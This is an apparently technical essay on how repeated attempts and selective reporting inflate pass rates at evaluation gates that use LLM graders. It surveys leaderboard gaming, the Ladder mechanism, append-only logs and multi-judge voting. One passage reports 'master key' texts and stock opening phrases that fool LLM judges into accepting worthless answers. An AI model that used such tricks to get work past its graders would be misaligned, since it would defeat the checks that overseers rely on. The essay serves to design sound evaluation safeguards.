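Nobody can correct for the number of attempts if the failed ones go unreported. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by a score computed from these votes. The graders there are people, but selective reporting works the same way with an LLM grader.

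Companies could test several unreleased versions of a model privately, then publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Another 16 Meta variants were on the site's separate ranking for models that read images. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the company with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place. Readers of the ranking had no way to know about the other results.

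To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of the model Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the effect of many variants, but one passage of the paper puts it at about 50 points from 20 variants and another at about 100 from ten.

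Arena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. It replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The gain then shrinks as new people vote. Arena also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for. The paper discloses that several of its researchers worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes in the ranking.

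Both sides can be right about the identical copies. A 17-point gap could easily arise by chance, but a company that is allowed to publish the higher score still benefits from it. If the reported margins of roughly ±21 points are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points above its true level on average. More votes would reduce this excess, which may partly explain why Arena's estimate is lower.

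New votes after release remove the part of a score that came from luck, but not the advantage of choosing, from 27 variants that really differ, the one Arena's voters like most. Arena regards this selection as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the chosen variant may suit the site without being better in general.

They asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena promised instead to mark some scores as "provisional" until enough new votes arrived. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private variants and gives them the results privately. A variant's score is preliminary until the variant has received enough votes after its release. The ranking lists only models available to the public,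 so readers still can't see how many variants a company tried and dropped.

### The Ladder mechanism

Private results also help a company decide what to try next. An operator can reduce this advantage by revealing less after each attempt. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a way to do this for machine learning competitions, where teams predict hidden labels and a public leaderboard shows their scores.

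A team can climb an ordinary leaderboard by submitting random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeping those that score above 50%, and taking the most common label among them for each question. Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on the scored questions, so the combination is right much more often, but it does no better than chance on other questions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) reports a simulation in which this attack raised a score on 1,000 questions from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions.

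The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best. If the best score is 70% and the margin is one percentage point, the Ladder shows 70% for a submission that scores 70.6% and 72% for one that scores 72%. The team therefore can't tell which of its small changes helped by luck.

Under the attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, *k*. The Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), where *n* is the number of scored questions. If submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, the ordinary leaderboard's error grows tenfold, while the Ladder's bound grows by about 26%.

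Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a contest on the competition website Kaggle through the Ladder, and got almost the same ranking as the original. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder didn't distort an honest ranking, but it doesn't test whether the Ladder prevents overfitting. They also offered a version that sets its margin automatically, but Zheng found that a team could game it by swapping one pair of labels at a time.

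A gate with an LLM grader could apply the Ladder's rule to its scores and withhold the grader's explanations. That would make it harder to tune a draft to the grader, but would also give honest authors less help. The rule doesn't stop re-asking, because it relies on the same submission always getting the same score. An LLM grader's score varies, so an author who resubmits one draft twenty times may still get a higher best score. The gate would also need to store each draft's first score and reuse it.

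The guarantee also weakens if one team uses several accounts. Zheng showed that the bound on the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so eight accounts double it. A team that opens a new account for each submission gets a reply every time, so the Ladder protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard.

### Attempts outside the log

ImageNet, an image-recognition competition, allowed two submissions a week to its test server. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 2014 and May 2015, including more than 40 in five days. Under the limit, the team could have made fewer than 50 over the whole period. The organisers warned that the team's published results might not be comparable with others' and asked it not to submit for 12 months.

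The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless. The server received all 200 submissions, but they came from so many accounts that no single account's record showed the total. A log must therefore link every attempt to a reliable identity. Keeping one count per task, as for near-duplicates, would also include attempts made from other accounts.

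Attempts on a private copy of the grader are harder to find, because they never reach the operator's server. The operator can ask authors to declare their private tests but can't check the answers. Regrading a sample of first-attempt passes with a different grader or with human reviewers may help, since drafts tuned to one grader should do worse with others. Corrections based on *n* can't work for an unlogged search, because the operator doesn't know *n*.

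### Logging at the gate

The system that accepts or rejects submissions should write the log, because authors have a reason to leave out their rejected attempts. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) describes such a system for AI agents that run machine learning experiments. The agent proposes a change, and separate software checks which files the change touches, decides whether to keep it, and writes exactly one record per trial.

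This software also creates a marker file before each trial and deletes it when the trial ends. If the program crashes during a trial, the marker remains, and no new trial can begin until the log has an entry for the interrupted one. A gate for LLM verdicts could do the same, so that nobody could keep an unwelcome attempt out of the log by stopping the program before it saved the verdict.

Wong compared this system with one that logged only successful trials. In one set of 20 trials, the second system recorded the seven valid ones and omitted the 13 failures. In another, all 30 trials failed, so the log was empty, as if nobody had run any. The second system was built to drop failures, so the 43 missing records out of 50 don't show how many trials real projects lose. In a separate set of tests, hashes stored in the full log showed that some runs had mistakenly started from the previous run's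 final state instead of starting afresh.

### Append-only records and their costs

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. Software permissions can stop authors from altering the log, but an operator who controls the server can get around them. Changes become visible if each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 2 from "fail" to "pass", its hash no longer matches the one in entry 3.

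An operator who alters an entry could quickly recompute every later hash, so an outsider should receive the newest hash regularly, such as once a day. Any later change to the entries it covers will then produce a mismatch with the outsider's copy. The gate can also send authors a receipt with the entry's number and hash, so they can check that the log includes their attempts. Neither measure exposes an attempt that the operator never recorded, and an author who benefits from a missing rejection is unlikely to report it.

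The log takes up little storage if the outputs are short. A million attempts at 10 kilobytes each take up 10 gigabytes. If each output is an agent's whole work session, at 10 megabytes, a million take up 10 terabytes. The operator can save space by storing each distinct output once and referring to it in the log by its hash.

Privacy is a harder problem. Support answers may contain customers' names, and rejected responses from a safety evaluation may contain dangerous instructions. If a customer has the right to have their data deleted, the operator can't keep that text in a log whose entries can't be deleted. The operator can instead store the text elsewhere and log only a hash of it, computed together with a long random string, as for an undisclosed prompt. If the text and the string are later deleted, the remaining log entries can still be verified.

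Most readers don't need the full log entries, so the operator can give auditors access to those and publish a short summary with each acceptance, such as "passed on attempt 5, with the second draft and the second version of the grader".

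## Several votes, limits on attempts and re-checks

Repeated verdicts help authors who can stop at the first passing one, but the gate's operator can also benefit from them by deciding in advance how many votes to collect and counting them all.

Suppose again that a grader passes 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, and that its verdicts are independent. A gate that requires at least two passes in three votes accepts 97.2% of good outputs and 2.8% of bad ones. Requiring all three passes lowers these rates to 72.9% and 0.1%.

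| Rule | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Average calls, good output | Average calls, bad output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 90% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Two passes in three | 97.2% | 2.8% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Three passes in three | 72.9% | 0.1% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Two passes in three, up to five panels | over 99.9% | 13.2% | 2.2 | 10.3 |

*The software asks for one vote at a time and stops when the remaining votes can't change the result.*

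In the last row, the author may ask for a new panel of three votes after each rejection. With five panels, a bad output has a 13% chance of acceptance, which is higher than with a single vote.

The number of votes within a panel matters too. If a bad output passes a single vote 40% of the time, it wins a majority of three votes 35% of the time and a majority of five 32% of the time. But if the operator starts with three votes and adds two more only after a rejection, the output's chance of passing rises to 42%. The operator therefore has to fix both the number of votes and the number of panels before grading starts.

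### Six votes on each draft

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) have one model write a draft, and *n* copies of a checking model vote on it separately. If fewer than *k* approve, the first model writes a new draft, and this repeats until one passes.

If a checker approves a draft with probability *a*, the chance of at least *k* approvals in *n* independent checks is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *a*ⁱ × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* from *k* to *n*. Let *B* be this chance for a bad draft and *G* the chance for a good one. If a share *d* of all drafts is bad, the bad share of accepted drafts is *dB*/[*dB* + (1 − *d*)*G*]. This is *b*/*s* from the earlier discussion of redrawing, with a panel instead of a single verdict. If a draft costs 1 and a check costs *c*, the average cost of an accepted draft is (1 + *nc*)/[*dB*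 + (1 − *d*)*G*].

The paper tests the method on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved an equation and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. Without checks, 62 of 100 final answers were wrong. In the second, a customer-service assistant built on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret, and it leaked information about the password in 11 of 50 replies (22%). With six votes and a threshold that the paper gives as four approvals, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong and 3.2% of 1,000 accepted replies leaked the password.

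The reported threshold doesn't fit the reported predictions. In earlier measurements, the checkers had approved 20.6% of wrong answers to the equation and 72.9% of right ones. With these rates, the formula predicts that 3.7% of accepted answers will be wrong if four approvals are required and 15.5% if three are enough, and Watts and Sokol report 15.5%. Their prediction for the password task, 2.2%, also matches three approvals, whereas four would give about 0.35%. The software therefore probably accepted drafts on a tied vote, and actually requiring four approvals might have worked better.

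The improvement on the password task was also smaller than the drop from 22% suggests, because the unchecked leak rate was lower in the main test than in the first sample. In the main test, the assistant leaked the password in 168 of its 1,137 replies (15%).

Each accepted answer to the equation cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. To get 1,000 acceptances, the system wrote 2,405 drafts and ran 14,430 checks, each costing 29% as much as a draft. According to the formula, a threshold of three rejects about 5% of right answers and a threshold of four rejects about 20%. In the password task, only one of the 137 rejected replies was acceptable. A false rejection does less harm here than at most gates, because the system writes another draft.

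### When more votes stop helping

Watts and Sokol prove that the share of accepted drafts that are bad can fall exponentially as spending on votes rises. The proof assumes that the draft with the highest approval rate is safe. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this when a model can write an enormous number of different drafts.

Suppose 1% of drafts contain a mistake so persuasive that checkers approve them 95% of the time. The other 99% are good, and checkers approve them 90% of the time. With one vote, about 1% of accepted drafts are bad. If all 20 of 20 checkers must approve, the bad share rises to 2.9%, and if all 100 of 100 must approve, it reaches 69%. A lower threshold, such as 75 out of 100, would accept nearly all drafts of both kinds and leave the bad share at 1%.

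Safety also becomes more expensive when some bad drafts are more likely than others to win approval. When Watts and Sokol assumed all bad drafts were equally likely to win approval, they estimated that cutting the bad share tenfold would add about 3.8 times the price of an unchecked output for the equation and 3.5 times for the password. When they gave each sampled draft its own approval rate, the estimates rose to 9.9 and 13.4 times that price.

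They also estimate that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked output for the equation and 160 times as much for the password. But they based these figures on only 100 drafts for one equation and 50 for one attack. Such small samples would probably miss a draft that fools the checkers but appears only once in 10,000 attempts.

### Nine judges and about two effective votes

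If a grader always passes a particular bad output, repeated votes from it won't reject that output. An operator can instead use different models and hope that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether they do, using nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula used earlier for repeated verdicts from one grader, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors would never raise that number above 2.6.

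Two judges with the same correlation are worth only 1.4 independent votes, so a pair should not be expected to do as well as all nine. Five are worth about 2.0, so the last four judges added very little.

The panel also did no better than its best member. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of language questions, the panel scored 77.7% and 88.7%, while the best judge scored 84.2% and 91.2%. Finding the best judge requires labelled examples, but the operator of a gate should have those anyway.

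All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 hardly changed the number of effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges and using a standard statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

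People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. They were worth 1.99 on a different benchmark, where they chose the better of two answers. Kohli did not test pass/fail gates, and newer models' mistakes may be less alike.

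*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checks, reports that the evidence on better ways of combining votes is mixed. CARE, a method that accounts for what the judges' errors have in common, beat majority voting on most benchmarks in its own tests. It also blocked two "master keys", short texts that make a judge accept a worthless answer. On average, attacks with single symbols or stock opening phrases fooled Llama 3 70B 81% of the time, Qwen2.5 72B 67% of the time and GPT-4o 15% of the time. Even if these errors were independent, a majority of the three would accept about 60% of such answers.

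### A second model or a second run

Using several different models can be more useful than running one model repeatedly. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models read 2,904 records of AI coding sessions in which the researchers had planted failures, such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions, and scored the severity of each failure from 1 to 10. The average score from different models consistently matched the reference scores better than the average of repeated scores from one model.

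Asking the same model repeatedly averages out random variation but not the model's tendency to be harsh or lenient. In one session, an agent saved a website token that was meant to be public, and the reference severity was 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 3 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7, for an average of 3.7. If GPT-5.5 consistently overrates this kind of failure, asking it three times would leave the average near 7.

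The best groups combined models from different companies. Apollo Research found that the errors of Claude models were strongly correlated, as were those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. But Kohli found that models from the same company were only slightly more alike than models from different companies, and each of the three most similar pairs contained models from two companies. The tasks may explain the difference, since averaging severity scores can balance a harsh model against a lenient one, but a majority vote on labels doesn't help if most models choose the same wrong label.

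The gains in Apollo's test were modest, with rank correlation with the reference scores rising from 0.90 for the best single model to 0.92 for the best group of three. That group cost $0.89 per session, compared with $0.42 for Claude Opus 4.8 alone and $0.044 for a pair of cheap models. Apollo chose the best groups on the same data it used to measure them, so even these gains may be overstated. The reference scores also came from language models, although the researchers agreed with them in 99 of the 100 cases they reviewed by hand.

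An operator who can use only one model can still form a fixed panel by giving that model differently worded prompts. Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, uses three judges with differently worded prompts for the same task and combines their verdicts. It reports that this cut the variance of its results by at least half, but gives no figures for accuracy. Because all three wordings count every time, nobody can pick the one that gives the desired verdict.

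### Voting until one side leads

The number of votes can also depend on the results so far, if the operator fixes the stopping rule. For example, the gate could collect votes until either passes or fails lead by two, then accept if passes lead and reject if fails do.

For a bad output with a 10% pass rate, two votes are both passes 1% of the time and both fails 81% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out and the gate takes two more. The chance of acceptance is therefore 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or 1.2%. The false rejection rate for good outputs with a 90% pass rate is also 1.2%. This rule takes 2.4 votes on average, compared with 2.2 for two passes in three, which has error rates of 2.8%.

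The 1.2% limit applies only to bad outputs with a pass rate of 10% or less. A bad output that passes 60% of the time has a 69% chance of acceptance under this rule.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, avoid this problem by using checks with a known chance of exposing any false claim. A person questions a language model about its claim and runs a series of checks. The person accepts the claim once the passed checks add up to a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects it at the first failed check or if the permitted rounds run out.

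For example, an organiser might want to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule must meet *J* requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement at random finds a conflict with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the model says. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim then stays below a chosen limit, even if the model adapts its answers.

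Requiring several passes in a row also rejects more true claims. If each check passes a false claim at most half the time, requiring five passes limits false acceptance to 3.1%. But if a true claim passes each check 95% of the time, because the model sometimes explains badly or the person makes a mistake, it passes all five only 77% of the time.

An LLM grader usually can't meet the proof's requirements, because some bad outputs may pass every check. Zhang and colleagues would allow a model to do the checking only if its chance of passing a false claim had a known limit, whatever strategy was used against it. Other methods estimate a grader's reliability from labelled examples, so their guarantees depend on how closely later submissions resemble those examples. In simulations where a second language model did the checking, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the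 rest for only some pairs of models.

### How many attempts to allow

A good output sometimes fails by chance, so a gate may allow a second attempt. Under the two-in-three rule, a second panel raises the acceptance rate of good outputs from 97.2% to 99.9% and that of bad outputs from 2.8% to 5.5%. A third panel adds less than 0.1 percentage points for good outputs but another 2.6 for bad ones. In this example, there is little reason to allow more than two panels for the same output, and a gate that receives many bad outputs should allow only one.

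Authors who submit a new draft each time may need more attempts, because the new draft may really be better. *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) set a limit of five attempts in a contest where AI coding agents set tasks for one another. An agent adds a feature to a real program and hides a bug in it. Automatic tests confirm that the bug exists. A fresh session of the same agent then reviews the code without knowing about the bug, and the task enters the contest only if this session repairs it.

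After five failed attempts at a task, its place stayed empty and the opponent received the point. The agents could not replace a failed task with an extra one elsewhere, so the failures remained visible in the results. Two of the weaker agents filled only 5 and 7 of their 15 places. Creating the tasks, including the failed attempts, cost $670 of the tournament's $2,109, and the repair checks cost another $158.

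A limit on attempts also cuts off authors whose next draft would have been good. The operator can offer them one appeal to a person, whose decision is final.

### Referring close cases to people

A gate can refer borderline cases to a person. In the earlier example with a threshold of 7, scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an output worth 6.3 passed 8% of the time. If the gate instead accepts scores of at least 7.5, rejects those below 6.5 and refers the rest, it automatically accepts the same output 0.8% of the time and refers it 34% of the time.

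The band creates more human work, much of it on good outputs. An output worth 7.5 would pass automatically only half the time and go to a person 48% of the time. A narrower band would save work but let more mistakes through. The operator can choose the width by grading labelled examples and counting the errors and referrals at each setting.

When a panel's votes are divided, the operator can send the output to a person. This catches many borderline items but misses mistakes that all the graders share. If Kohli had sent every divided case to a person, people would have decided 681 of the 1,000 pairs, and 9.1% of the 319 automatic decisions would still have been wrong.

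A referral to a person also has to count as an attempt. Otherwise an author could withdraw the output before that person decides and resubmit it, hoping for a clear pass.

### Testing accepted outputs again

The operator can look for lucky passes by testing accepted outputs again. In SWE-Duel, a task needed only one successful repair to enter the contest, and the agent's work varied from run to run. Minn and colleagues therefore ran the repair check three more times on 44 of the 134 contest tasks. The agents repaired 35 tasks all three times, eight tasks twice and one task not at all, so 121 of the 132 repeat runs succeeded.

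They conclude that lucky admissions were rare, but with only one such task in 44, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.4% to 12%. Three runs also can't classify each task reliably, since an agent that fixes a particular bug half the time will succeed in all three runs one time in eight. The randomness came from the agent's repair, which ordinary tests then checked, so the result doesn't show how often an LLM grader accepts something by luck.

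At a gate with an LLM grader, the re-test needs entirely new votes, because the author may have obtained the original pass by trying repeatedly. Suppose a bad output has a 10% chance of passing each vote, and the operator requires two passes in three. If the original pass counts as one of the three votes, the output needs only one pass in two new votes, which happens 19% of the time. With three new votes, its chance is 2.8%.

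In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the grader accepted about 700 good outputs and 123 bad ones when each output had five attempts. A re-test with three new votes would keep about 680 of the 700 good outputs and 3 of the bad ones, reducing the bad share from 14.9% to 0.5%. This would take about 1,800 calls.

The re-test works less well if only 75 of the 300 bad outputs are borderline, with a 40% pass rate, and the rest never pass. About 69 bad outputs get through in five attempts and about 24 of those pass the re-test, so the bad share falls from 9.0% to 3.5%. In both cases, a failed re-test has to be final or count towards the limit on attempts, or the author can start again.

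Repeating a test can't reveal the mistakes it makes every time. Minn and colleagues also read 50 randomly chosen cases in which an agent had lost only because its repair failed the hidden tests for the bug. In 45 cases the agent had missed the bug, and two were unclear. In the other three, the repair was valid but the test accepted only one solution. Those three repairs would have failed again on a rerun, so any human review should cover rejections as well as acceptances.
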